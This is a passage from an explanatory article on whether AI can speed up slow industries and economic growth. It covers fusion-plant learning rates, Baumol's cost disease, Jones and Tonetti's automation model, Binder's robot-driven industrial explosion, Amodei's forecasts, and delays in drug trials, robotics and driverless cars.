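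Ten plants amount to 3.3 doublings, so these estimates imply a learning rate of about 20%, close to the rate for solar panels. The team's simulations gave an average of 19.5% for magnetic designs. The average was 30% for designs that compress small fuel pellets with lasers or other drivers. That figure is even less reliable because the studies contained no estimate for a first plant of this kind, so the researchers took the estimate for a first magnetic plant and added 30%.

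Past learning rates for ordinary nuclear plants range from 2% to 15%, apart from the negative ones. Here is how much the assumption matters if the first fusion plant costs $12.60 a watt:

| Assumed learning rate | Tenth plant | Hundredth plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11.80 | $11.00 |
| 10% | $8.90 | $6.30 |
| 20% | $6.00 | $2.90 |
| 30% | $3.90 | $1.20 |

*Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham et al., 2026) cites models in which fusion supplies much of the world's electricity if plants cost a few dollars a watt and climate policy is strict. At higher costs, its share is much smaller. Fusion would get close to the necessary cost by the hundredth plant at a learning rate of 20%, but not at 10%.

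Small fusion machines made in factories might get cheaper with experience faster than ordinary reactors, but the early evidence on manufacturing is discouraging. Woodruff and colleagues describe how planners of the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion device, severely underestimated how hard its new components would be to make. Its sponsors cancelled it after costs rose substantially.

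Woodruff and colleagues review industry and investor reports that forecast electricity costs of $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour for the first commercial plants, falling to $60 to $100 after substantial learning. Cutting the cost from $175 to $80, the midpoints of these ranges, would take about 11 plants at a learning rate of 20% and about 170 at 10%. At 2%, no realistic number of plants would be enough.

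## How slow industries limit growth in models of AI

Industries whose costs hardly fall can end up taking most of an economy's spending while everything else gets cheaper. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep going to almost as many concerts, the slow industry's share of spending rises. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

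Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half build houses and half make furniture, and people want one set of furniture for each house. Furniture makers then become ten times as productive while builders stay the same. Nine workers can now make all the furniture, and the other 91 build houses. Output of both goods rises by 82%, and housing goes from half of all spending to 91%. Even if furniture needed no labour, output would only double. American construction looks like a real example, because its prices have risen much faster than others since 1970, according to official figures.

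*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies Baumol's point to AI. It treats AI as the latest stage in the automation of one task after another, and argues that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In its model, growth can also explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research, so the argument for slow growth holds only if some tasks remain slow to improve.

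### The weak-link calculation

A weak link is a necessary task that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. How tightly it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, buyers use only about 5% more of it relative to the other, so its share of their spending falls.

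Now divide all the tasks in an economy into group A, which AI will make unlimited, and group B, which it won't change. Economists usually combine them like this:

$$Y^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} = a\,Y_A^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + b\,Y_B^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the amounts of work done by groups A and B, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each group's share of total cost equals its share of the right-hand side. Group A's share is written $s$.

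When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so group A's term shrinks to zero as $Y_A$ grows without limit. That leaves $1-s$ of the original right-hand side. Solving for output gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = (1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here is the increase in total output for three different shares:

| $\sigma$ | 2% of costs (about the share of software) | One third of costs | Half of costs |
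|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | Doubles |
| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38-fold | 512-fold |

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, often uses the software example. His talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the rule that an infinite amount of one task raises output by that task's share of the economy. This holds only for small shares and a $\sigma$ of about 0.5. With half the economy automated, output doubles if $\sigma$ is 0.5, increases 512-fold if it is 0.9, and has no limit if it is 1. The case for slow growth therefore requires tasks to be poor substitutes, with $\sigma$ well below 1.

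The formula also holds the inputs to group B fixed, so it ignores any workers who move there after AI replaces them. If they were just as good at the remaining tasks, as in the furniture example, they would multiply output by a further $1/(1-s)$. With a third of costs automated and $\sigma$ at 0.3, the gain would then be 78% instead of 19%. Retraining programmers as electricians takes time, so 19% is a better guide to the first few years and 78% to the long run.

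Even 19% would be a lot by ordinary standards. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to the American growth rate, which Jones notes has stayed near 2% for 150 years.

### Evidence on how easily tasks replace one another

Nobody has directly measured $\sigma$ for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it at 0.3 in the March version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, relying mainly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital such as machines and buildings. A survey of those studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, while two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

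Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits. When wages rise, a firm can cut back on the work people do or hand some of it to machines. The studies measure both responses, but $\sigma$ covers only the first, so it should be lower than these figures.

That reasoning is sound for past machines. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) notes that the estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 concerns traditional capital, and its model of developing economies tries values from 0.8 to 1.6 for substitution between AI and formally employed workers. Those values don't contradict a low $\sigma$, because they describe AI replacing workers, not one task replacing another. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other AI modellers have used higher values for tasks, from 0.5 to 0.67, and that estimates for computing and labour in research range from no substitution to easy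 substitution. With half of the economy's costs automated, raising $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.67 increases the gain from 35% to about fourfold.

All the estimates also come from fairly modest price changes, whereas the formula assumes that $\sigma$ stays constant even as the price of some tasks falls to zero. With larger changes, firms might redesign their products to need less of the scarce work, or run out of ways to do so.

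The history of computers gives some independent support for an elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) below 1. Computing power has become much cheaper, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% at its peak around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have bought enough additional computing to raise that share. The share did rise in the late 1990s, when prices were also falling fast, but in Jones and Tonetti's model that can happen when computers take over many new tasks at once. The later fall suggests that computing complements other work, but it doesn't show whether $\sigma$ is closer to 0.3 or 0.8.

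Software itself also seems to have weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what a program should do, check the code and get people to use it.

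Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 for the tasks that go into a release, in which case the calculation takes the same form as Amdahl's law. A 2.8-fold increase in coding then produces 30% more releases if coding makes up 36% of their cost:

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3$$

On those assumptions, unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56%. The real limit could be higher, because coding activity includes trivial changes, each release may now contain more, and teams may need time to reorganise around faster coding. But these are early results from the industry where AI is most useful, and most of the extra activity has not yet reached customers as extra products.

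### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti first used their model to explain past growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding workers, skills or capital. Their data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and the computer, car, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

In their model, either people or machines can do each task. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The savings come afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would:

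$$\text{productivity growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times (\text{machine improvement} - \text{human improvement})$$

The baseline combines people's improvement with everything unrelated to automation, and $s_K$ is the share of income that goes to capital owners. For private business, the baseline is about −0.1% a year, $s_K$ is 0.35, and machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these account for productivity growth of 1.2% a year.

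To separate the two parts, the pair needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

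They also assume that the next tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, which says that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking or handling objects. People are slow at the hard tasks, so those tasks use a lot of labour, and machines take them over first. Building work doesn't fit this assumption very well, because electricians and plumbers do a lot of it and machines have taken over little of their work on site.

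With these assumptions, the pair estimated that private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth if machines had improved just as fast but never taken on tasks they weren't already doing in 1950. Better machines raised productivity so much because firms kept finding new tasks for them.

The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic" and plan to improve. If the true automation rate was half as high as those answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

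### Forecasts for the next fifty years

To model the future, the pair added a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, so higher output leads to more ideas. But each advance makes the next one harder to find, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues found for chips.

They ran the model at two speeds. In one run, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, a scenario that Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" in his slides from May. Both runs use a $\sigma$ of 0.3 in the March paper:

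| | Past pattern continues | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the current trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a mathematical result that no real economy could reach. It means that growth keeps accelerating until the equations stop describing anything possible. Still, it shows that weak links don't guarantee slow growth. The second run also starts with growth far above the actual American rate, so it works better as a high-end case than as a forecast.

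Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But if the past pattern continues, the two outcomes are almost impossible to tell apart for 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the pair gave in February, describes explosive growth arriving "with a 75-year delay". That delay does not apply to the faster run.

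Changes to the paper help show which results are robust. In January, Jones and Tonetti used a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and found that output would be 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The March paper put these gains at 3% and 13%. In May, Jones showed similar gains for the slower run, which is based on past patterns, but growth in the faster run now reached 13%. Weaker substitution made little difference to the slower run because Jones and Tonetti refitted the rest of the model to the same history each time.

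The long-run forecast is much more fragile. It depends on $\Phi$, the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back. If $\Phi$ is below 1, growth settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth, which the pair set at 1% a year. In March, the slow run had a $\Phi$ of 0.95, so growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. In January it was 1.40, which is above 1 and therefore implied infinite income in about 178 years. A forecaster could accept either version for planning the next few decades but shouldn't put much weight on what either implies for the year 2200.

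### What the critics dispute

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) criticized many arguments against explosive growth for lacking numbers. Jones and Tonetti supplied some numbers, which makes it easier to see where people disagree.

The pace of automation matters most. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the latest "Moore's law everywhere" run. It also predicts that general-purpose robots will match typical workers by about 2030, and argues that $\sigma$ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Most of the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have affected them much. According to the blog, a later version of the paper shows slow growth almost entirely because it uses a $\sigma$ of 0.2, not because of its automation rate.

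The March results suggest otherwise. Both runs use the same $\sigma$, and speeding up the machines was enough to change the outcome from 2.5% growth in 2075 to infinite income before 2060. This supports the blogger's broader view that much depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks, which can't be determined from the model.

Jones answers optimists with historical examples. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and growth stayed near 2% throughout. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. He also cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, who have since become more numerous and better paid. Reading scans is only part of their job, so they still had plenty of other work when software began to help with it. These examples show that a technology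 can be impressive for decades before it removes the last weak links. They are less useful as a guide to an AI that could learn most jobs, since none of those earlier technologies could.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the structure of the model. It has a single stock of ideas that improves every machine, but companies have strong reasons to direct research towards bottlenecks. It also leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds up further AI research separately from other ideas. And it uses past data to estimate how research produces ideas, although AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment. Jones and Tonetti's framework would count these as capital, so adding them would mostly mean faster automation.

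The objection about directing research is a good one, but spending doesn't always remove a bottleneck. Heavy spending helped make solar panels cheap, but it didn't do the same for Katerra's buildings or for new drugs before 2010.

Other economists have built models in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one with a network of linked innovations, where this can happen if automation advances fast enough. Even forecasts for a single decade vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and another of 0.7 points from a reply that changed some of the first estimate's assumptions.

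The model may also be too optimistic because people are its only slow input. It leaves out land, fuel and waiting time, so nothing in it limits growth once machines can do every task. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, notes that AI won't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may also change slowly. Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy to remain after 2030. A power plant built by robots could still wait years for a grid connection, and a drug trial that follows patients for a year would still take that long.

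## Whether AI and robots can speed up slow industries

Growth models can show how much a bottleneck matters, but not how long it will last. Some people expect AI to succeed where earlier digital tools disappointed because each of those tools sped up only one task. Design software, for example, produced drawings faster but didn't change the work of electricians, inspectors or lorry drivers. An AI that could do everything a skilled person does could work on all of these workers' tasks at once.

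An AI that directed all the work of making a product could redesign the product instead of speeding up one step. On a building site, it could change the walls, the cables and the order of work together, which separate subcontractors struggle to do. Robots in sawmills, cement works and lorries would also make materials cheaper, which an individual builder couldn't do even with free labour on site.

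The optimists also expect AI to run experiments, operate robots and prepare applications for approval. Paperwork is the easiest of these to speed up. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders wrote to investors that the company's AI can cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". But nobody can write the report until the trial has ended, and faster permits have so far led to little reactor construction.

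All of this depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Damon Binder, a researcher who makes one of the strongest arguments for fast growth, tried to automate his own job and failed. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing all human work.

### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered how much a very capable AI could speed up in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even these would face five limits:

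- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow no faster for a cleverer scientist
- missing data
- systems too chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and the duty not to harm people
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to be strict at first and then loosen, except those set by physics. An AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment, build instruments to collect missing data, or help improve how clinical trials work.

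His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

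He is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others:

$$\text{project time} = \text{rounds in sequence} \times (\text{planning} + \text{experiment})$$

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with four weeks of planning and eight weeks in the laboratory, for a total of 120 weeks. If planning were instant, the project would take 80 weeks. If better choices of experiments also halved the number of rounds, it would take 40. A tenfold speed-up would require finishing in 12 weeks, enough for only one eight-week round in the laboratory. So most of a tenfold gain across biology would have to come from running more projects at the same time, and Amodei expects most of these discoveries to be independent of one another.

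The history of drug development counts against part of this argument. Amodei lists genome sequencing among the major tools, yet drug research became no more efficient as sequencing got cheaper. He would answer that sequencing machines only produce data, whereas the AI he envisions would do a biologist's whole job. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude discovered a molecular machine that may work as a new kind of gene editor. This early result supports Amodei a little because it is the type of discovery he had in mind, though it is a long way from a treatment.

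Amodei's public forecasts have become bolder. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years, and that he expected "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast" (transcript in Patel's *Dario Amodei*). Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that getting there could take only one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue could follow perhaps one or two years later, or five at most. In November, in a video for investors, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible.

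Amodei was more careful in his 2024 essay, where he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. He thought that cancer deaths might fall by 95% or more, but that some rare cancers could persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or early 2028, the original 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038, so the new deadline of late 2036, which he set while selling shares, assumes that things go fairly well.

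### Robots that build robots

The fastest growth forecasts concern factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described three stages of industrial growth. AI would first direct human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers and build more factories and robots, and the number of robots would double about once a year with today's machinery. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

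The estimate for tiny machines rests on experience curves and on comparisons with living things. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses one such comparison, with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Fruit flies show that physical things can multiply that fast, but the Epoch team considers the comparison weak evidence about AI. The team also complains that almost nobody has worked out how long AI workers would need to develop any particular technology. That gap matters for technologies such as nanofactories, since nobody has built even a simple one.

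The yearly doubling has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated it from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The method goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief, who used such tables in 1945 to project American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder added the robots and computers needed to replace every worker, then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it used its output to build more of itself.

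The result depends on how much of that output people reinvest. In simplified form,

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{0.69}{r \times \text{share reinvested}}$$

where $r$ is what the economy produces in a year, after replacing worn-out equipment, divided by the value of its equipment and buildings. Binder's figures imply an $r$ of roughly 0.8. Reinvesting everything doubles output in about ten months, and reinvesting half doubles it in about 20. If people kept consuming four-fifths of output, as Americans do now, a doubling would take just over four years.

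The cost of the robots themselves adds little to the estimated time for the economy to double. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would take much longer to double because each robot also needs a factory, metal and electricity. Construction delays raise the estimate to somewhat under two years, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring it closer to two.

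An economy that doubles every year still has to start small, because few factories can run without people. The wait depends on the starting size:

| Robot-run sector's starting share of today's output | Time to match today's output, doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

Binder expects existing factories to shorten this by switching to robots and machine tools, but he still thinks total production would take several years to double. Electricity would double in about four years and again in another two.

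That first doubling would require growth of 19% a year, while American generation grew by about 3% in 2024. But China nearly doubled its electricity output between 2001 and 2006 using human workers. Binder's figure is therefore fast but not unheard of, at least for a country that makes building power stations a national priority.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task, and an American electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, longer than several of Binder's doublings.

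The tables can also miss scarce machines because they measure inputs by dollars spent. An item that accounts for a tiny share of an industry's costs looks unimportant even if only one company makes it, as with ASML's newest lithography machines. Binder found that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth much, but customers can't always get a machine sooner by paying more.

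On regulation, he argues that a state or country that banned the robots would lose business to its neighbours, so someone would allow them. That is plausible for steel or solar panels, which manufacturers can ship. The argument is much weaker for a house in San Francisco, which needs the city's permission wherever its parts come from. His growth rate also deliberately excludes medicine, because an economy of mines and factories can expand without doctors.

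Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because his calculation makes it hard to argue that factories and mines are inherently too slow to multiply, but it assumes that the AI to run them exists.

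### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to use the product. Methods can improve suddenly, but the other two steps depend on customers, managers and regulators, who learn from each round of use before they allow the next.

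Electric power is a historical example of how slowly a new technology can raise productivity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines, reorganise the work and change how they hired and trained people.

They expect even slower change where mistakes are dangerous. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real use it missed two-thirds of cases. Ordinary testing had failed to reveal the flaw, so there is a practical reason for caution about such tools, even if some of it is also bureaucratic habit.

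Binder says that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor, discussing the same adoption figures, reply that a computer cost far more to try and that most people used AI only occasionally. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Those hours have surely risen. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in each of the previous three years, to $9-10 billion in 2025. But Kapoor and Narayanan repeated their argument in May 2026, and fast sales of a coding assistant don't contradict it. Programmers can try such a tool in an afternoon and undo its mistakes, but a builder pouring concrete can't.

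Patel objected that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee is harder to bring in than an AI that can read all of a firm's files in minutes. If AI were as capable as a person, he suggested, slow adoption would be hard to explain. Amodei answered that large firms still have to get a tool past their lawyers and security staff. Both may be right at different stages. Firms had to redesign themselves around electric motors, but an AI worker could do some of that redesign itself. Until AI can do so reliably, the adoption of electricity remains a reasonable guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI.

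### Delays that more workers can't remove

Some delays have little to do with a shortage of labour. For example, observing whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years, however many AI scientists work on it.

Human trials and the regulator's review together typically take just over seven years. At that speed, a drug would have to start animal tests by early 2027 and enter human trials by late 2029 to reach patients by the deadline of late 2036.

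Amodei thinks better drugs would shorten the trials. Today's are large and slow, he argues, mainly because most new drugs barely work. The arithmetic of trials supports him. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's average effect divided by the natural variation between patients. A weak drug with a $d$ of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one four times as strong needs 25. A company can recruit 25 patients far more quickly. Amodei cites the Covid vaccines and suggests that about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well.

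A drug with a strong effect can be tested on fewer patients, but not always in less time. High infection rates sped up the Covid trials, but in a slow disease even a perfect drug looks no better than a placebo until the placebo patients get worse. A company can sometimes enrol more people instead of waiting longer, since 10,000 people followed for one year produce about as many early cases as 1,000 followed for ten. But the larger, shorter trial can't reveal a side effect that begins in the fifth year.

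Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. That limit comes from consent and safety, so adding researchers doesn't relax it.

Amodei also suggests measuring earlier signs of whether a treatment works, as HIV trials do with the amount of virus in the blood. AI might find similar signs for other diseases, or simulate the body well enough to predict the result. He thinks reliable measures of ageing would matter most, because it could otherwise take decades to find out whether a drug extends life.

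Researchers first have to check that a new signal tracks the disease. They can do some of this without waiting, by testing stored blood from people whose later health they already know. But a signal that predicts who will fall ill may not show who benefits from treatment, which was the doubt about Aduhelm. To check this, researchers need completed trials of both drugs that worked and drugs that didn't, and few trials of Alzheimer's drugs have succeeded.

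AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that computation can replace slow experiments. It often predicts in minutes a structure that once took months of laboratory work to determine. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over five decades, and there is no comparable collection of data on how the whole human body responds to new drugs. AI should therefore shorten the wait for new treatments soonest in diseases that already have plenty of data or a good early sign of whether a treatment works. For other diseases, researchers still have to collect the data, and they can do so only as fast as the disease progresses.

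### Data centres, robots, laboratories and driverless cars

Several current projects show which delays give way to money and software.

**Data centres.** AI companies have more money and urgency than almost any other builders. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Large construction projects can evidently move very fast when the owner already has a building and cash and is installing many copies of the same standard equipment. But the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

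Other developers have had to wait for electrical equipment. In mid-2025 the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years. Skilled labour is also short. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated that year that the United States might need half a million new electricians over the next decade. Companies can end both shortages by building transformer factories and training people, but this takes years.

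Financial risk also slows construction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in February that building data centres too early could be "ruinous" if revenue arrived even slightly later than forecast. So although Anthropic expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" within two years, it builds less than it would if it were certain.

Robot prices are already low. Binder says the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But how soon a robot pays for itself also depends on how fast it works and for how many hours. A $30,000 robot working at a fifth of a person's speed for 40 hours a week would take nearly two and a half years to pay for itself instead of six weeks, not counting repairs.

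Sales suggest that robots' limited ability is still the main obstacle. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. The total in use grew by 9% to about 4.7 million, and at that rate it would double in about eight years. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements, so sales could still rise rapidly once AI can control robots well. But reaching Binder's tens of millions of new robots within a few years would require annual sales many times the 2024 number.

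In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted over 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They attributed the mistaken claims largely to its software, which had misread the measurements. The robots had sped up making samples much more than checking results.

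A later project reported a result that is easier to check. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks said that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. It did this over six rounds of experiments, using earlier results to design later rounds. This supports Amodei's idea of AI as a scientist who runs experiments, though in this case each reaction takes hours and a failure hurts nobody.

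Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars had to learn on real roads, where each expansion had to wait until the previous one looked safe, and the process took more than two decades.

Waymo, Google's sister company, went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than half a million in November 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. That is still only about 0.2% of Uber's weekly trips and deliveries worldwide. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

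When cars share the same software, one fault can take all of them off the road at once, just as one improvement can reach all of them overnight. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, Carscoops reported.

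Even Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show whether its cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over the distance Waymo analysed. A difference between three fatal accidents and one could easily be chance. Waymo can collect evidence faster by putting more cars on the road, but regulators have to allow this before they know whether the cars have fewer fatal accidents.
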